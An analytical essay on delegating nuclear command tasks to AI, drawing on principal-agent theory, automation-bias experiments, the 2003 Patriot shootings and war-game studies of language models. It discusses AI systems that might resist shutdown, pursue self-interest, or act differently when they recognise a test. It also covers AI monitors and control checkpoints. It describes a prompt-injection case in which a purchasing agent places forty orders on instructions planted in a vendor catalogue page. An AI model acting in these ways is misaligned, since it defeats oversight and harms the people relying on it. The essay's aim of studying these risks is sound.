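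Monitoring becomes logging and inspection. Software can record every input and output, and inspectors can replay the same case many times. But in *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) expects monitoring to be expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. He also cites other legal scholars who find it circular to have people supervise a system built to outperform them. A second AI system could monitor the first. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous, because the second system can fail in the same ways and its presence may lead people to trust both too much.

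Feaver's six forms of monitoring translate unevenly. The counterparts in this table are inferences from his theory.

| Form of monitoring | Counterpart for software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited delegation | Restrict the data, tools and actions the software can reach | Software that only informs can still mislead the people who act |
| Incentives | None, unless designers give the software something to gain | Something to gain is also a motive to depart from instructions |
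| Screening and selection | Tests before deployment | Results hold only for that version, and for crises that resemble the tests |
| Fire alarms | Operators and outside researchers who report bad outputs | Secrecy keeps most outsiders away |
| Police patrols | Logs, audits and independent teams that try to make the system fail | A log shows what the software did but may not explain why |
| Revoked authority | Switch the software off or restore an older version | Staff may no longer be able to do the work by hand |

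*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that people with security clearances and backgrounds in ethics, computer science and nuclear operations flag, annotate or correct the software's outputs. The system would keep a history of every change, as Wikipedia does. This could partly replace outside fire alarms, but it would work best in peacetime, because nobody would have time to write a correction during an attack.

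The concept of shirking needs the most adjustment. Kolt observes that the usual problem with human agents is motivation, whereas with AI agents it is often competence, as when a customer service program gives wrong answers about an unfamiliar situation. By that distinction, faulty warning software would be more like the crews at Minot, who believed they were loading dummy warheads, than like General MacArthur. Feaver's model deals mainly with disagreement and is much less useful for understanding honest mistakes.

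### Who bears the penalty

Fines and prison cannot deter software that values neither money nor freedom. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions against AI agents, including disabling them, barring them from certain activities, confiscating their assets, and modifying or destroying them. It also warns that designing such sanctions involves many difficulties. Several of the sanctions are closer to repairs than to punishments. For example, switching off a defective warning system protects the country from that defect but does not make the replacement more obedient.

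*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues instead that AI systems with property rights would have something to lose, so sanctions could deter them as they deter people and companies. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that software programmed to care about its own resources would have exactly the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that software built to value its freedom might resist being switched off. Both objections seem especially strong for nuclear forces, because a retaliation system that valued its own survival would have a stake in the war, as a general under attack does.

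The penalty could instead fall on people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) recommends influencing an AI agent through incentives for its human principal, although that person cannot check every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" (quoted in Hays). That leaves open which humans would answer for a particular failure.

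Commanders are the obvious people to hold responsible. After Minot, Defense Secretary Gates could dismiss the Air Force's leaders because people under them had skipped checks they knew how to make. A commander who relied on a flawed model might have followed every procedure and had no way to see the flaw. Dismissing that commander might lead the next one to demand better tests, but also to hide faults. Suppliers could lose contracts and their reputations, but no company could pay for the damage of a nuclear war, and the courts that would order payment might not survive it. If one office wrote the specification, another chose the data and a third approved the result, each could plausibly blame the others, and perhaps nobody would be held responsible.

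*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, puts less weight on the novelty of AI. It argues that AI continues a long trend, from artillery to strategic bombing, of distancing those who use force from those who bear its consequences, and that AI does not fundamentally alter the moral structure of war. That may be right about blame, but deterrence requires someone who fears the penalty beforehand and can do something about the fault.

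### Finding the fault before the act takes effect

In the earlier inspection game, monitoring deterred officers and sometimes caught a departure in time to prevent harm. It cannot deter software that has nothing to lose, so the theory implies that monitoring a machine is useful only if it finds a fault before the act takes effect.

This requirement is mild for routine work, because engineers can learn from one bad maintenance forecast and correct every copy of the software before the next, but a launch allows no such correction. Checks on advisory software have to come before the president is briefed, because a false warning takes effect when the president believes it.

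*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how such a check might work with a business example. A manufacturer's purchasing agent reads the inventory, compares quotes and may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. It places forty bad orders because the instruction to buy came from a page in a vendor's catalogue, not from the buyer. Ordinary security checks find nothing wrong, since the agent's identity is valid and it has permission to use every system it touches.

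The book's remedy is a checkpoint between the agent and every tool it uses. It checks whether the action falls within the agent's delegated authority, where the instruction came from, whether the action is reversible and how much of the budget remains. It then allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person, and logs every decision. Under the sample policy, an agent with a trusted instruction may read and draft freely, but all orders, payments and deletions go to a person because they are irreversible.

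A permissive action link similarly blocks the act whatever the reason for attempting it, so it would presumably stop software as well as it stops a rogue officer, provided the software does not hold the code. Hays notes that the designers of these locks slowed the launch process to leave time for human oversight, which may conflict with AI systems tuned for speed.

The checkpoint has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It checks each action separately, so it can miss a harmful sequence of permitted actions. In a nuclear crisis, alerts and force movements might each look reasonable but together bring two countries close to war. The human review also becomes a formality if the reviewer approves everything by reflex.

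Lin's tests of whether a nuclear use of AI is relatively safe include whether people have time to review the output, whether they can compare it with a clearly correct answer, whether the rest of the system can work without the AI, and whether an independent mechanism can prevent the worst result. Using AI to predict which parts will wear out does well on these tests. Using it to choose targets long before a war at least leaves time for review. Software that judged an enemy's intentions during an attack would do badly, because people would have only minutes to check its output and nothing reliable to check it against.

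### The case for a machine agent

The best argument for a machine is that it would lack many of the interests that make officers hard to control. Software has no career to advance, unlike the missile crews who cheated at Malmstrom. It has no service budget to defend, and it could not bargain with a president by withholding public support, as Obama's military chiefs did. It also does not get tired on a night shift. Governments that fear their own generals have another reason to prefer a warning program, because it has no ambition to rule.

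Consistent execution would also help civilians. Unlike General LeMay, a program with fixed rules would apply the same threshold in every crisis, so leaders who had read the rules would know in advance what they had authorised. They could also test the program far more thoroughly than they could test any officer, by running it through 10,000 simulated crises and resetting its memory each time. They could then install identical copies of the tested program at every command post.

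Machines might also improve the monitoring of people. Lin suggests that AI could sift the large amounts of information needed to continually check whether nuclear personnel are reliable, and pass anything worrying to a human reviewer. It could also help confirm the identity of people entering a weapons site. People would usually have time to correct a mistake in either task.

The arguments about fatigue and repetition are the strongest, and they apply even to simple automation. The claim that software has no interests is weaker. Kolt cites a legal view that computers are more trusted than people because "they do not embezzle", but notes that lawyers expressed it decades before today's AI agents. He finds limited but growing evidence that current agents pursue something like self-interest.

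The protection against coups also has a drawback. A general planning a coup needs soldiers who will obey, and so does a president who orders a reckless strike. Replacing launch crews with software would remove people whose refusal might stop either of them, so whoever controlled the software would need fewer accomplices. This is an inference, but it follows closely from the fact that an American president today has the authority to launch nuclear weapons but almost no ability to do so alone.

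Consistency can also be a weakness. When one officer misreads a signal, a colleague with different experience may see the mistake, but identical copies of a program would probably all misread the signal the same way.

### How faults get into the software

Replacing an officer with a machine removes the officer's ambition, but the machine may still not do what civilians want, because the people who build it have their own interests and blind spots. Faults can enter through the specification, the training data and the supplier's choices.

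A specification is the designers' statement of what the software should do. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares it with the authority that a principal expressly gives a human agent. The law treats such instructions as always incomplete and fills the gaps in two ways. Implied authority covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require, and a duty of loyalty means the principal need not list every forbidden act. Eisenhower relied on something similar when he told commanders to use nuclear weapons only in "grave necessity" and expected the generals to know what he meant.

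Software may not fill gaps in its instructions the way an officer would. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that AI systems tend to interpret tasks in ways that no human employee would, especially where the instructions depend on unstated assumptions. Someone has to supply them with an organisation's standards of conduct, and they may still struggle to balance those standards against other instructions. An officer learns the standards over a career, but engineers would have to work out which ones matter in a nuclear crisis, and might not notice a missing one until the software broke it.

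Training data create a different problem. Lin explains that bad inputs tend to produce bad outputs, and that people can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against known facts. No nuclear power has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers have no records of such an attack and would have to rely on exercises and simulations, which reflect planners' beliefs about how an enemy would behave. If the planners are wrong, the software may reproduce their error while appearing to confirm it independently. Hays adds that an adversary might corrupt the data.

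False inputs may still cause errors in well-trained software. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the 1979 training tape as a real attack.

Suppliers also make choices. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, fears that private developers may put innovation ahead of safety, and that important military technology may develop without the American government's knowledge. A supplier can also want tighter limits than its customer does. In March 2026, *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* by CNAS, a Washington research institute, described an escalating dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted access to the company's technology without guardrails, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned against mass domestic surveillance and weapons that choose on their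 own whom to kill. The dispute was partly about whether the supplier or the elected government's officials should set the limits.

A supplier may also deliver a fault without knowing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts how intruders got into the software build system of the American company SolarWinds. The finished update contained a hidden entry point that was not in the source code. SolarWinds signed the update with its own certificate, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The company held recognised security certifications throughout. As at Minot, each group trusted a check that someone earlier in the chain appeared to have made.

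### What 10,000 clean tests would prove

Testing is the main substitute for choosing a trustworthy officer, so it matters how much a perfect record is worth. Suppose a system goes through *n* independent simulated crises without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

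(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a system handles 10,000 test crises without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. If the system judged a hundred serious alarms a year, roughly the number NORAD faced around 1980, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about one failure every 33 years. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

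The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If engineers made 10,000 crises by slightly varying 50 basic scenarios, the record might provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 6 per cent. Changing the model after the tests also weakens the evidence, because the trials tested a system that is no longer in service.

The most important assumption is that real crises resemble the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of real crises are of a kind the testers never imagined, and the system fails in half of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, or 50 in 10,000, which is nearly 17 times the bound. The system could still pass every test. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis. If he is right, nobody can establish that the tests are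 representative, and running more tests would not solve the problem.

Language models add another reason for doubt, because developers and outside testers have reported since 2025 that advanced models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could build up a clean record that applies only to tests. Simpler software has an advantage here, since a conventional warning program cannot tell an exercise from an attack.

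Testing can still find serious faults in time. Suppose a company postponed the release of a new model because internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A general could not use that model's failure rate to judge a warning system, but the company would have acted on the fault before release, when agency theory suggests the discovery is most useful. A military command may find it harder than the company did to postpone a system if it believes a rival already has one.

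### From the president to the model

Principal-agent theorists describe war as a chain of delegation. *War is Governance*, in the Michigan Law Review, finds conflicts of interest between civil society and elected officials, between those officials and military commanders, and within the military itself. *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility*, from Walton College at the University of Arkansas, extends the chain to machines by treating the Army, at each level of command, as the principal of its autonomous platforms. Buying AI from a company would put at least one more organisation between the president and the agent doing the work.

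The following chain is an inference about how a warning system with a purchased model might look. Actual contracts could allow more access to some of the links.

| Link | What the principal can see | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| President to STRATCOM | Briefings, exercises and any reports the president requests | Whether AI shaped a briefing, unless someone discloses it |
| STRATCOM to contractor | The contract, the delivered software and the results of agreed tests | Training data, design decisions and known weaknesses that the contract does not cover |
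| Contractor to model | Parameters, training records and logs, if the contractor built the model itself | Why a particular input leads to a particular output |

A president knows less about each successive level down this chain. Suppose a contractor's engineer notices a fault, and three successive levels must each pass on the warning before it reaches the president's staff. If each does so 90 per cent of the time, the staff hear of it about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). This can happen even if everyone is honest, because some people will decide that the fault is too technical or too minor to mention.

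Secrecy makes the problem worse. Hays names proprietary systems and excessive compartmentalisation as the main barriers to understanding AI in nuclear command and holding anyone accountable for it. The engineers who understand the model may lack clearance to learn how STRATCOM uses it in a crisis, and the officers who know that may have no right to examine the model. A fault that takes both kinds of knowledge to recognise could then go unnoticed.

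There may also be many such chains. Shanahan reports that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many other military networks feed information into them. Leaders who had carefully audited one model could still receive a conclusion shaped by another model.

AI agents could lengthen the chain further by creating agents of their own. Kolt explains that under common law, an agent may generally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the two cannot communicate. Eisenhower set a similar condition for nuclear use, and Ellsberg's account of Admiral Felt suggests how easily authority can spread below the people meant to hold it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends ensuring that an agent can pass on only part of the authority it holds. This would keep the powers from growing, but leaders would still need to know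 how many agents were using them.

Rehman describes a proposal by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre for AI companies to give the American government much greater insight into their most advanced models and faster access to them. In return, the companies might receive intelligence about foreign adversaries, computing resources or federal sites for their data centres. Rehman compares this with the custodial role of the Atomic Energy Commission. Civilian custodians of a model could examine its training records and run their own tests without relying on the supplier or STRATCOM. But knowing what they had would be harder than counting bombs, because the number of parameters in a model does not show how it will assess an unfamiliar attack.

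## Experiments on human supervisors and on language models in crises

A government will probably want a person to catch the software errors that its tests missed, however careful the tests were. That person is useful only if they notice a wrong output and are willing to overrule it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, such as a warning officer who passes on a false alert, and errors of omission, in which someone does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, such as an officer who overlooks an attack the software missed. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable, and could lead an officer to dismiss a true warning.

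### How readily people follow a machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds, a supposed team member then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their original answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been through extensive testing, and whether its advice was correct.

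Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the rate depended on how much participants already knew about AI. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant would change an answer.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about it) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
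| Experience (programming, use of AI products) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

The figures only partly support this explanation, because changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants got about 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The upper end of the curve also depends on only 25 participants, those who answered both knowledge questions correctly.

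In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They analysed responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group changed theirs almost equally often for both.

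Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the figure seems to include people who kept an answer the AI had agreed with. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice.

The cadets' result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public, though the difference in the main result remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They also took the survey three years after the public, when people had more experience of AI. A further limitation is that nobody's life depended on the answers.

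The task also differs from nuclear warning in that the researchers measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could see enough to check the advice. An officer in a warning centre cannot look at the missile and has to rely on other instruments, which may have the same fault. The officer may also have seen the system work correctly for years. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

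### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's radar detects and identifies targets, and a computer manages the launch of missiles against them. Raytheon, which makes the system, has described it as having "automated operations" that a person can override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

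On 23 March a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado returning to base for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the crew fired under rules that allowed self-defence. Both airmen died. On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had illuminated it. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) lists no injuries from that incident.

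American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the campaign, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Nine were ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) were the friendly aircraft. Eleven targets are too few to establish an error rate, and the 18 per cent figure leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone. The incidents do show that a human override was not enough to prevent two fatal mistakes in eleven days.

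John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, blamed how the Army had prepared its crews. He wrote that without adequate crew training, the result is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense (2017)). CNAS (2017), which published his report, attributes the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Horowitz and Kahn add that Army practice favoured the automatic settings. On this view, the crews were doing roughly what the Army had taught them, so telling them to be more sceptical would not have been enough.

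*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of AEGIS, its shipborne air-defence system. It finds that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. But giving people more control does not guarantee a better result. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

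The Tornado crew died because soldiers acted on a system's warning that they were the target and had little time. A president considering launch under attack would be in a similar position, but would have minutes instead of seconds and more people to consult.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Patriot crews had to judge whether the computer had identified a target correctly. Someone supervising a language model might have to judge its advice on whether to threaten or fire on an enemy, which is harder to check. Several researchers have studied the choices such models make when they play national leaders.

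Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty.
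2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and adjusted the territory each side held. The side that had acted more forcefully generally gained.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They received a description of each action but not its numerical score. A side won outright if it built a large enough lead in territory; otherwise, the side that was ahead at the end won. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and reported the change only to the side that had made the move.

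Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins against other models, no deadline** | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Wins against other models, with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| **Reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
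| **Reached the level of threatening cities or higher** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, both through simulated accidents |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. That figure overstates actual use because it counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two that only threaten the enemy's homeland. Claude's highest-ranked action was one of these threats in 10 of its 14 appearances. Some models did choose real strikes, including GPT-5.2 on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, when it was about to lose.

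None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when they were losing badly. They sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose about 7 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the opponent retreat. After an action at any nuclear level, including signalling, the other side de-escalated about a quarter of the time.

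GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This change was hard for its opponents to predict. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing or restraint in its written reasoning just before GPT-5.2 made the moves that ended in all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen slightly less extreme actions in both cases, and the accident rule escalated them to that level.

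### Later and earlier studies

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, was a much larger study with less dramatic results. The researchers asked eight American and Chinese models questions about nuclear policy. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and asked each resulting question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

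The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

These rates are compatible with Payne's because the two studies count different things. Payne counts a game as nuclear if a model reaches the nuclear level even once. Games in his tournament averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 8 per cent chance of being nuclear, about 92 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear choice (1 − 0.92³¹). Real choices in a crisis are not independent, but the calculation shows how a modest rate for each decision can make at least one nuclear choice likely over a long confrontation.

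The best-known earlier study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024). In its war games among invented countries, most models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Payne has since shown that a deadline may change a model's behaviour, and Jensen and colleagues have shown that the country in the scenario also affects it. Seven of their eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

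In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and did not represent differences between opponents well. But the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would have been slower than the models to use nuclear weapons.

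### Whether the results apply to real command

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. A more forceful action generally gained territory, territory decided the winner, and civilian deaths did not count against a player. A concession would usually have brought a model closer to losing. Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. According to one, "success requires decisive nuclear action", and according to another, the models would lose their allies if they backed down. A person who took such a game seriously might play it as the models did.

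Yet different models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules do not fully explain the results. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In one game about an expected enemy first strike, Claude began by pulling its forces back and cited gaps in the intelligence in its written reasoning. The games are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, but better evidence that the choice of model matters.

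The effect of deadlines is less certain than it looks because Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, including an imminent enemy attack and the overthrow of the government. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would settle much of the question.

Fictional stakes are a familiar problem in war games, since human players know that nobody will die. Payne suggests that language models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but they would presumably lack it in a real war as well. A model may still respond differently to a game than to a request for real advice. Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, while all nine models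 in the study answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

Touchent's game used two invented countries competing for a resource called "oranium". Only one had nuclear weapons, so it could destroy the other without fear of retaliation. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds and let each model choose only the tenth. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Since the situation was identical, the language must have affected the advice. Three of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested chose nuclear options more often after the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. That shift is easier to defend than one caused by language, because a threat to national survival is relevant to the decision.

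Any of these results may also be out of date by the time a government buys a system. Payne expected new versions to replace his models soon, and six months later Jensen and colleagues were testing newer versions of Claude and Gemini. Some tendencies may outlast a single version. Payne noticed that his models resembled their predecessors in an earlier tournament of simple cooperation games, where Google's were ruthless and OpenAI's cooperative. But a command could not tell from that resemblance how a newly installed version would behave.

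The largest gap is that neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play under the same conditions. Payne contrasts his models with national leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but this compares behaviour in a game with behaviour in real life. People have used nuclear weapons in games, as the players in the 1962 West German exercise did. To find out whether the models are unusually aggressive, researchers would need to give officers and officials the same briefings, list of actions and rules for winning.

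### Unpredictability as a problem for supervisors

A defender of these studies can reply that unpredictable behaviour is an important finding even if the crisis is artificial. Supervisors have to judge from past conduct how far to trust a person or a machine. If GPT-5.2's restraint in one kind of game was a poor guide to its behaviour in another, supervisors would also have difficulty predicting how a model that had behaved well in peacetime exercises would act in a crisis. This argument can hold even if the games don't closely resemble a real war, provided that a real crisis would differ from the tests in ways that affect the model, which seems likely.

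Jensen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of inconsistency. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and at least four agreed 67 per cent of the time. These figures partly reflect the test's design, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. A military command could choose a less random setting, which would make the answers more repeatable but not necessarily better, and would hide how close the model had come to recommending something else.

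Because a model's answers vary, a test that asks a question only a few times can miss a recommendation the model sometimes makes. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in one out of ten answers to a question, an evaluator who asks five times has a 59 per cent chance of never seeing that recommendation (0.9⁵), and would need to ask 29 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At Gemini's rate of 1.9 per cent, the evaluator would need to ask nearly 160 times, by the same reasoning as the 3 ÷ *n* bound on test failures. An officer who asked once in a crisis would see one answer and might assume that the model gives it consistently.

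Human advisers are inconsistent too, but a command could run a model hundreds of times on the same question and show the officer the full range of recommendations. That would help with randomness, but not with errors caused by a misleading briefing used in every run.

How much harm bad advice does also depends on who receives it. Suppose a model gives bad advice in one crisis out of ten. If officers accepted bad advice about 8 per cent of the time, as the West Point cadets did, they would accept it in fewer than one crisis in a hundred. If they accepted everything, as a poorly trained Patriot crew might, they would accept bad advice in one crisis out of ten. Nuclear officers might do worse than the cadets, who could compare a wing or a tail with a picture, because there is no such reference for checking a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike. None of these experiments tested nuclear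 officers with a language model's advice.

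## AI in today's nuclear command and the rules requiring a human decision

Outsiders do not know whether any nuclear officer already receives advice from a language model. Lin wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that the public did not know how any particular country used AI for any specific task in nuclear command. Officials and analysts have described some plans and general uses, mostly for work far removed from a launch, but governments have said more about what they will not let machines do.

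### Known and suspected uses in the United States

General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in a March 2025 statement that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted in Hays). He wrote that this would require data scientists and advanced computing platforms, and that he saw opportunities to bring AI into the architecture of nuclear systems. Since the command was still asking for specialists, it probably had little AI in its most sensitive work, though Cotton did not say so.

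Fifteen months later, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said some work continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyber attack. But the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it to support analysis and planning in Iran.

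The Nuclear Threat Initiative sounded more alarmed in September 2026, when it described AI's role in nuclear operations as "an emerging reality". The two accounts are closer than they seem, because Scharre and Depp were describing the Pentagon's priorities, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative also counted the intelligence, cyber operations and wider information around nuclear forces. An analyst who uses AI to follow a conventional war may shape what a president believes if that war turns nuclear.

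| Function | What is public | What is not established |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | The Pentagon said in 2023 that it would use AI to help watch the airspace over Washington | Whether similar software helps to judge missile warnings |
| **Intelligence** | The Pentagon uses AI for analysis, including in Iran | Whether AI-assisted analysis reaches the president's nuclear briefings |
| **Planning** | The Pentagon uses AI for conventional planning | Whether AI helps to choose nuclear targets or missile routes |
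| **Maintenance** | The Air Force adopted an AI program in 2023 that predicts when parts will fail | How much of the nuclear force it covers |
| **Cyber defence** | Scharre and Depp report work on nuclear command networks | What the software may do without a person's approval |

Lin cites the airspace and maintenance programs to illustrate what AI might do for nuclear forces, but does not present either as part of nuclear command.

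AI could also enter nuclear command indirectly. Hays explains that the Pentagon has to fit its new digital command systems into a larger project to connect the sensors and forces of all the services. If the nuclear and conventional networks share data, a conclusion produced by AI on the conventional side could reach a nuclear command post without a label identifying it as AI-generated. This is a guess about the future design, but it would explain how AI could influence nuclear decisions even while the Pentagon gives nuclear AI a low priority.

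### Thinner evidence on Russia and China

The meaning of "nuclear command" varies between countries. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that the Chinese term for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American term covers everything from situational awareness to managing forces. If Chinese and American officials both promised human control of nuclear command, they might therefore be promising different things.

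Su and colleagues quote Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in the governance of cyberspace, who wrote in January 2025 that opaque AI in facilities "such as nuclear control systems" complicates decisions and raises doubts in an emergency. His article shows that a Chinese expert shares a common Western worry, but not that China has installed such a system. Su and colleagues also cite research on China's fear of missing a precise or stealthy attack. That fear gives China a reason to automate its warning systems, but it is weak evidence that China has done so.

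The best-documented Russian cases are still two Soviet systems: the partly automated satellite system that misled Petrov's command centre, and Perimeter. Outsiders have not confirmed media claims that Perimeter now uses AI.

Russia's official position is also less clear than China's. The Japan Times (2024) reported in May that Paul Dean, a US State Department official, had urged both countries to match American, British and French declarations that only humans would decide on nuclear use. China did so in November 2024 in a joint affirmation with the United States. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), including Russia, have accepted the principle in some form. But in December 2025 the UN General Assembly listed such declarations from the other four and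 none from Russia.

### What the promises and laws cover

The main commitments differ most in how much of the path to a launch they cover.

| Commitment | Operative words | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **US posture review, 2022** | A human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Which actions are critical |
| **British defence AI strategy, 2022** | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | What leaders must know in order to exercise control |
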